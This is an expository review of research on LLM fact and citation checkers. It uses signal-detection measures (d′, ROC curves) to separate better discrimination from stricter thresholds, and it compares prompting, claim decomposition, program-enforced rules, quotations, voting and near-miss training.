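Take a checker that accepts 95% of supported claims and 15% of unaddressed ones. Its d′ is 1.64 − (−1.04), or 2.68. If a stricter prompt lowers the two shares to 85% and 5%, d′ is 1.04 − (−1.64), which is 2.68 again. The false support rate has fallen by two thirds, but the checker is no better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. The table applies these rates to 1,000 citations, 100 of which do not address their claims. The last row adds a checker that really is better, accepting 95% of supported claims and 5% of unaddressed ones:

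| Checker | d′ | Bad citations passed | Good citations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.68 | 15 | 45 | 65% |
| Stricter | 2.68 | 5 | 135 | 41% |
| Better | 3.29 | 5 | 45 | 68% |

The stricter checker stops ten more bad citations at the price of 90 more false alarms.

A real checker's impressions may not follow two equal bell curves, so it is more reliable to vary the threshold and plot H against F, which gives an *ROC curve*. Making a checker stricter moves it along the same curve, while making it better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones raises the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the checker rates a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. If the bell curves are a fair approximation, the stricter legal prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* raised d′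 from 1.4 to 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 1.4 to 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Asking how strong the support is

In many bad citations, the source supports only a weaker version of the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 198 pairs of claims in a benchmark called ForceBench. One claim in each pair is slightly stronger than the other, and the passage they both cite justifies only the weaker one. For example, one passage gives the average number of people infected by one Ebola patient as around 1.5 to 2.0. The justified claim repeats the range, and the stronger one gives the number as 2.0. In other pairs, the stronger claim turns an association into a cause, "may have been" into "were", a trial in children into a trial in patients generally, or a fact from 2019 into a current one.

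A checker passes a pair only if it scores the justified claim higher than the other. Ties count as failures, so a checker that accepted or rejected every claim would fail every pair.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash judged each claim separately. They failed on 47.2% of pairs overall with an ordinary prompt asking whether the passage supported the claim. Failures fell to 24.5% with a second prompt, which told them to work out the strongest claim the passage justified and decide whether the given claim went beyond it.

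The second prompt also named the five kinds of exaggeration in the benchmark, which might have shown the models what to look for. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a version that asked about strength without naming them, and the failure rate was again 24.5%. In another control, they kept the new answer labels but told the models to focus on irrelevant qualities, such as fluency and the authority of the source, and the failure rate was 50.9%. The improvement evidently came from the question about strength, not from the list or the labels.

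The experiment shows that models can often detect the exaggeration when asked about it, but it is less clear whether the prompt made them better at detecting it or only moved their thresholds. With the second prompt, a claim either passed or failed, and the published scores imply that the models put a pair in the wrong order about once in 792 judgements. Apart from any unusable replies, the other failures were ties, in which a model accepted both claims or rejected both. Rejecting both is a false alarm on the justified claim, but the failure rate counts it the same as accepting both. Moving a threshold from below both claims to between them would also break ties without changing d′.

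### Checking every part of a claim

A checker may also accept a claim because the evidence supports its most prominent part, without examining the rest. Liu and colleagues tested for this with claims whose main point matches the evidence but whose less obvious part conflicts with it. Finding the conflict usually requires combining several facts, such as those in two sentences of a clinical report. GPT-5-mini generated the claims, and people removed the ambiguous ones, leaving about 200 each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts.

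The table gives the results for clinical trial reports, in percent. The ordinary false claims come from an existing benchmark and have one obvious error. The d′ column compares the supported claims with the hard false ones:

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Hard false claims rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 2.0 |
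| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3 | 85.1 | 73.4 | 1.2 |

Every model rejected fewer of the hard false claims than of the ordinary ones. The largest drop was on charts, where Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary claims and 60.6% of the hard ones.

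Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to thresholds, not reasoning ability. That explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which have almost the same d′. Sonnet rejected 12 points more of the hard claims than Gemini but accepted 10 points fewer of the supported ones. The explanation does not fit GPT-4o mini, which separated the two kinds of claims much less well than the other models.

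They then gave Gemini 3.0 Flash four other prompts. One stated their open-world rule (accept what is not contradicted) and another their closed-world rule (reject what is not supported). The other two each combined one of these rules with an instruction to list the parts of the claim first. The results from these four prompts and the default lay along one ROC curve, and Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve. Listing the parts made the open-world rule more lenient and the closed-world rule stricter. Even with the strictest prompt, the model rejected hard claims less often than ordinary false ones, and every improvement meant wrongly rejecting some supported claims.

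The error seems to come from difficulty combining facts. Supplying the relevant facts one by one did not consistently help the eight models. Adding notes on how the facts fit together helped consistently, and the models rejected nearly all the hard claims about clinical trials and tables when they were also given the final conclusions.

In these experiments, the evidence contradicts the part of the claim that the checker overlooks, so they test incomplete checking rather than silence. A checker that skips that part would miss the problem whether the source contradicted it or didn't address it, but the results don't measure how often checkers mark unaddressed claims as supported. Prompts can also do more than move a threshold when the missing step is simple, as the rule with reasoning did in CROWN-QA when a text stated its coverage.

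One possible remedy is to split a claim and check each part separately, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a checker accepts 95% of supported parts and makes its errors independently, it will accept only 86% of fully supported claims with three parts. If the source doesn't address one of the three parts, and the checker accepts 15% of such parts, it will accept the claim 14% of the time. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if checking each claim as a whole would accept far more than 14% of these partly supported claims.

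Checking each part of a claim separately sometimes helps. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a claim states that a gene variant increases the production of one protein, alters another and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The correct verdict is "refuted" because of the last part, but the checker accepted the whole claim. When it received the three parts separately, it accepted the first two and rejected the last.

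Larger tests are less encouraging. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on complex rumours from Twitter, using news articles as evidence. The model's F1 score was 0.564 without splitting the claims into parts. It rose to 0.627 when annotators supplied both matching evidence and the correct verdict for each part, but with the matching evidence alone it was 0.549. When a model predicted the verdicts on the parts, the score was 0.596, but it varied too much between runs to establish a gain.

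Most systems have no evidence matched to each part of a claim and give the checker the same documents for every part. On a larger collection of claims, this lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688, and on claims about COVID-19 it made little difference. Akhter and colleagues left out rumours that the evidence could not settle, so their scores do not show how splitting claims affects the way a checker handles a source's silence.

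Splitting a claim into parts can also go wrong. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was to leave a compound claim whole and accept it on partial evidence. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions led the model away from the fact it was supposed to check.

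### Telling a writer to stay within its material

A simple instruction works much better on models that write answers. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions, with reference material that usually covered only one or two of the parts. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score they need, and whether an average of 70% is enough.

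With no guidance on how to use the material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part that it did not cover. Haiku's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. The models still answered nearly all the parts that the material did cover. Llama withheld an answer on 7% of them, up from 1%, and Haiku on none.

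This is a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect is too large to be an accident of the sample. Still, the same instruction may not fix a checker. A writer chooses its own claims, so it can say that the material doesn't address a point and move on, but a checker has to judge a sentence that someone else wrote, which may be very close to what the source establishes. Checkers also usually have the instruction already. The ordinary ForceBench prompt included an instruction to use only the cited passage, and models still failed on nearly half of the pairs.

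The errors that remained in the pilot were mostly exaggerations of points the source covered, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". Checkers also had trouble identifying these exaggerations. When Haiku judged the answers written under the instruction, it found an added claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers and found an added claim in 17% of Haiku's and 19% of Llama's. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22.

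### Verdict rules and quotations enforced by a program

A program can overrule a checker whose verdict does not fit the rest of its answer. Pavlíček and colleagues tried this with a version of Qwen 3.5 that has 9 billion parameters. The model gave a verdict on each claim, together with an assessment of each passage, and the program changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it broke any of four rules:

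- "Supported" and "refuted" each need at least one passage that the model assessed the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- "Supported" also requires the model to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the model finds passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- If the claim reports what someone said, a second call to the model must confirm the speaker, the statement and its time.

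On 293 claims, the program changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from correct to wrong, five went from wrong to correct, and nine were wrong before and after. Most of the losses were on AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. The rule about reported speech caused seven of the ten losses. For example, the program applied the rule to a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb of speech.

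In another case, the model reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was refuted but then gave "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch but could only substitute "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five such cases among the claims that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the model's assessments of the passages pointed to the right verdict, so a program that used them to correct the verdict would have done better.

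Rules like these can only make a checker stricter, and they depend on the checker's account of the evidence. If it misreads a related passage as support, its verdict still satisfies the rules. This seems to have happened often. When the system searched a small set of passages chosen by annotators, it gave definite verdicts on 15 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". When it searched all of Wikipedia, where related passages are plentiful, it gave them on 48. Some of those verdicts may be right, because the annotators could have missed evidence in Wikipedia, but the rules did not stop the increase.

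The effect on accuracy also varies from model to model. Pavlíček and colleagues applied the first three rules to ten models that read identical evidence. One model gained four correct verdicts, while another lost 15. The model that lost 15 often reported incomplete coverage even when its verdict of "supported" was correct.

Requiring a quotation makes the program's check more reliable, because it can search the source for the quoted words. But a genuine quotation may not fully support the claim. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's quotations often did not. A person or another program therefore has to assess how much of the claim the quotation supports.

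Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a procedure that divides the work between language models and a program. Two models propose quotations for or against a claim, and the program checks whether the quotations are real. Another model, the auditor, then judges what each quotation establishes without knowing whether it was proposed for or against the claim. The program works out the verdict from the quotations that pass, or gives no verdict if none pass.

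The researchers compared this procedure with single models on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Every checker received the evidence that annotators had chosen, mixed with passages written for other claims. In a second test, only the passages for other claims remained, so a definite verdict usually had no proper basis:

| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Supported claims recognised (of 105) | "Supported" with evidence removed (of 300) |
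|---|---|---|---|
| Single 9B model | 186 | 72 | 11 |
| Single 27B model | 156 | 44 | 7 |
| Quotations, 9B model in every role | 164 | 69 | 13 |
| Quotations, 9B model with 27B auditor | 153 | 47 | 7 |

Requiring quotations did not reduce false support when the 9B model filled every role. Using the 27B model as the auditor or the only checker reduced the number of cases from 11 or 13 to 7, but also lost more than 20 supported claims. These counts of false support are small, and they fit the researchers' conclusion that the models differed mainly in how readily they reached a verdict. The 27B model may have performed worse because the researchers had developed its prompt for the 9B model.

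A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim, as one error in the second test shows. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the passages, written for an unrelated claim, mentioned a prank website called React 365. The proposing models quoted this passage as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the program returned "refuted".

The procedure did better as a second opinion on the single 9B model's verdicts. Replacing the model's verdict with the procedure's only when at least one quotation had passed raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195, though it also overturned seven correct ones.

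### Several checkers voting

Asking the same 9B model five times and taking the majority verdict worked about as well. Pavlíček and colleagues shuffled the passages before each reading, and the vote was correct on 196 claims. Nearly all of the gain over a single reading was on refuted claims, where correct verdicts rose from 74 to 83. On the 45 claims labelled "not enough information", the single reading and the vote each got 33 right. Voting removes errors that vary from one reading to the next, and the model's errors on these claims evidently did not vary enough.

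Different models can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine models provides. If k judges make errors whose average correlation is φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in 1,000, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. About half of these shared errors were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", and no vote among the nine could have corrected them.

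Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 27B Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B both erred on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. A panel could instead accept a claim only when its models are unanimous, but a stricter threshold like this usually produces more false alarms.

### Training on near misses

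The best evidence of a real improvement in separation comes from training, though the results are mixed. Qiu and colleagues' DeBERTa classifier failed on related passages after training on unrelated ones, and they also tried mixtures of training examples. After training on a mixture of easy cases, the classifier recognised only 18% of the 54 related but insufficient passages. It recognised 77% after training on two kinds of near miss, and 92% after training on both easy cases and near misses.

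A classifier could score well on those 54 passages by answering "not enough information" every time. But the larger test sets also contained supported and contradicted claims, and the full mixture again did better than near misses alone, with an F1 score for "not enough information" of about 0.80 compared with 0.66. This score falls when a classifier gives that answer too often.

The same training had a different effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, this model was too cautious, answering "not enough information" on 45.3% of the test claims when only 34.5% had that label. Training on the full mixture brought the figure down to 34.3% and raised the F1 score for contradicted claims from 0.53 to 0.80, so the model became better at telling the three kinds of claim apart. But it became worse at recognising insufficient passages, identifying only 86% of the 54, down from 96%.

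Liu and colleagues had less success with their partly contradicted claims. They trained Qwen3-8B on similar examples using two methods, and the model mostly learned to reject more claims. Models may learn to recognise that a passage lacks a fact more easily than they learn to combine several facts to find a conflict, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

Training examples can also let a checker succeed without reading what it is supposed to check. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) describes four training sets that had no contradicted examples, so a checker could label every example correctly without looking at the patient's report. Checkers trained on these sets passed existing tests of whether they used the evidence but made little use of the report.

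The researchers tried to reduce the error with a training set called BRACE, which includes contradicted examples. They tested a small classifier, ModernBERT-large, on evidence retrieved from articles kept out of training. Training on BRACE gave a larger area under the ROC curve than training on another pool of examples in three of the four retrieval conditions. The area ranged from 0.825 to 0.991 with BRACE and from 0.521 to 0.856 with the other pool. This measure does not depend on a threshold, so greater strictness alone cannot explain the improvement. On the original test examples, switching to BRACE changed the area by between −0.037 and +0.050, depending on the checker, so the benefit appeared mainly when the evidence was unfamiliar.
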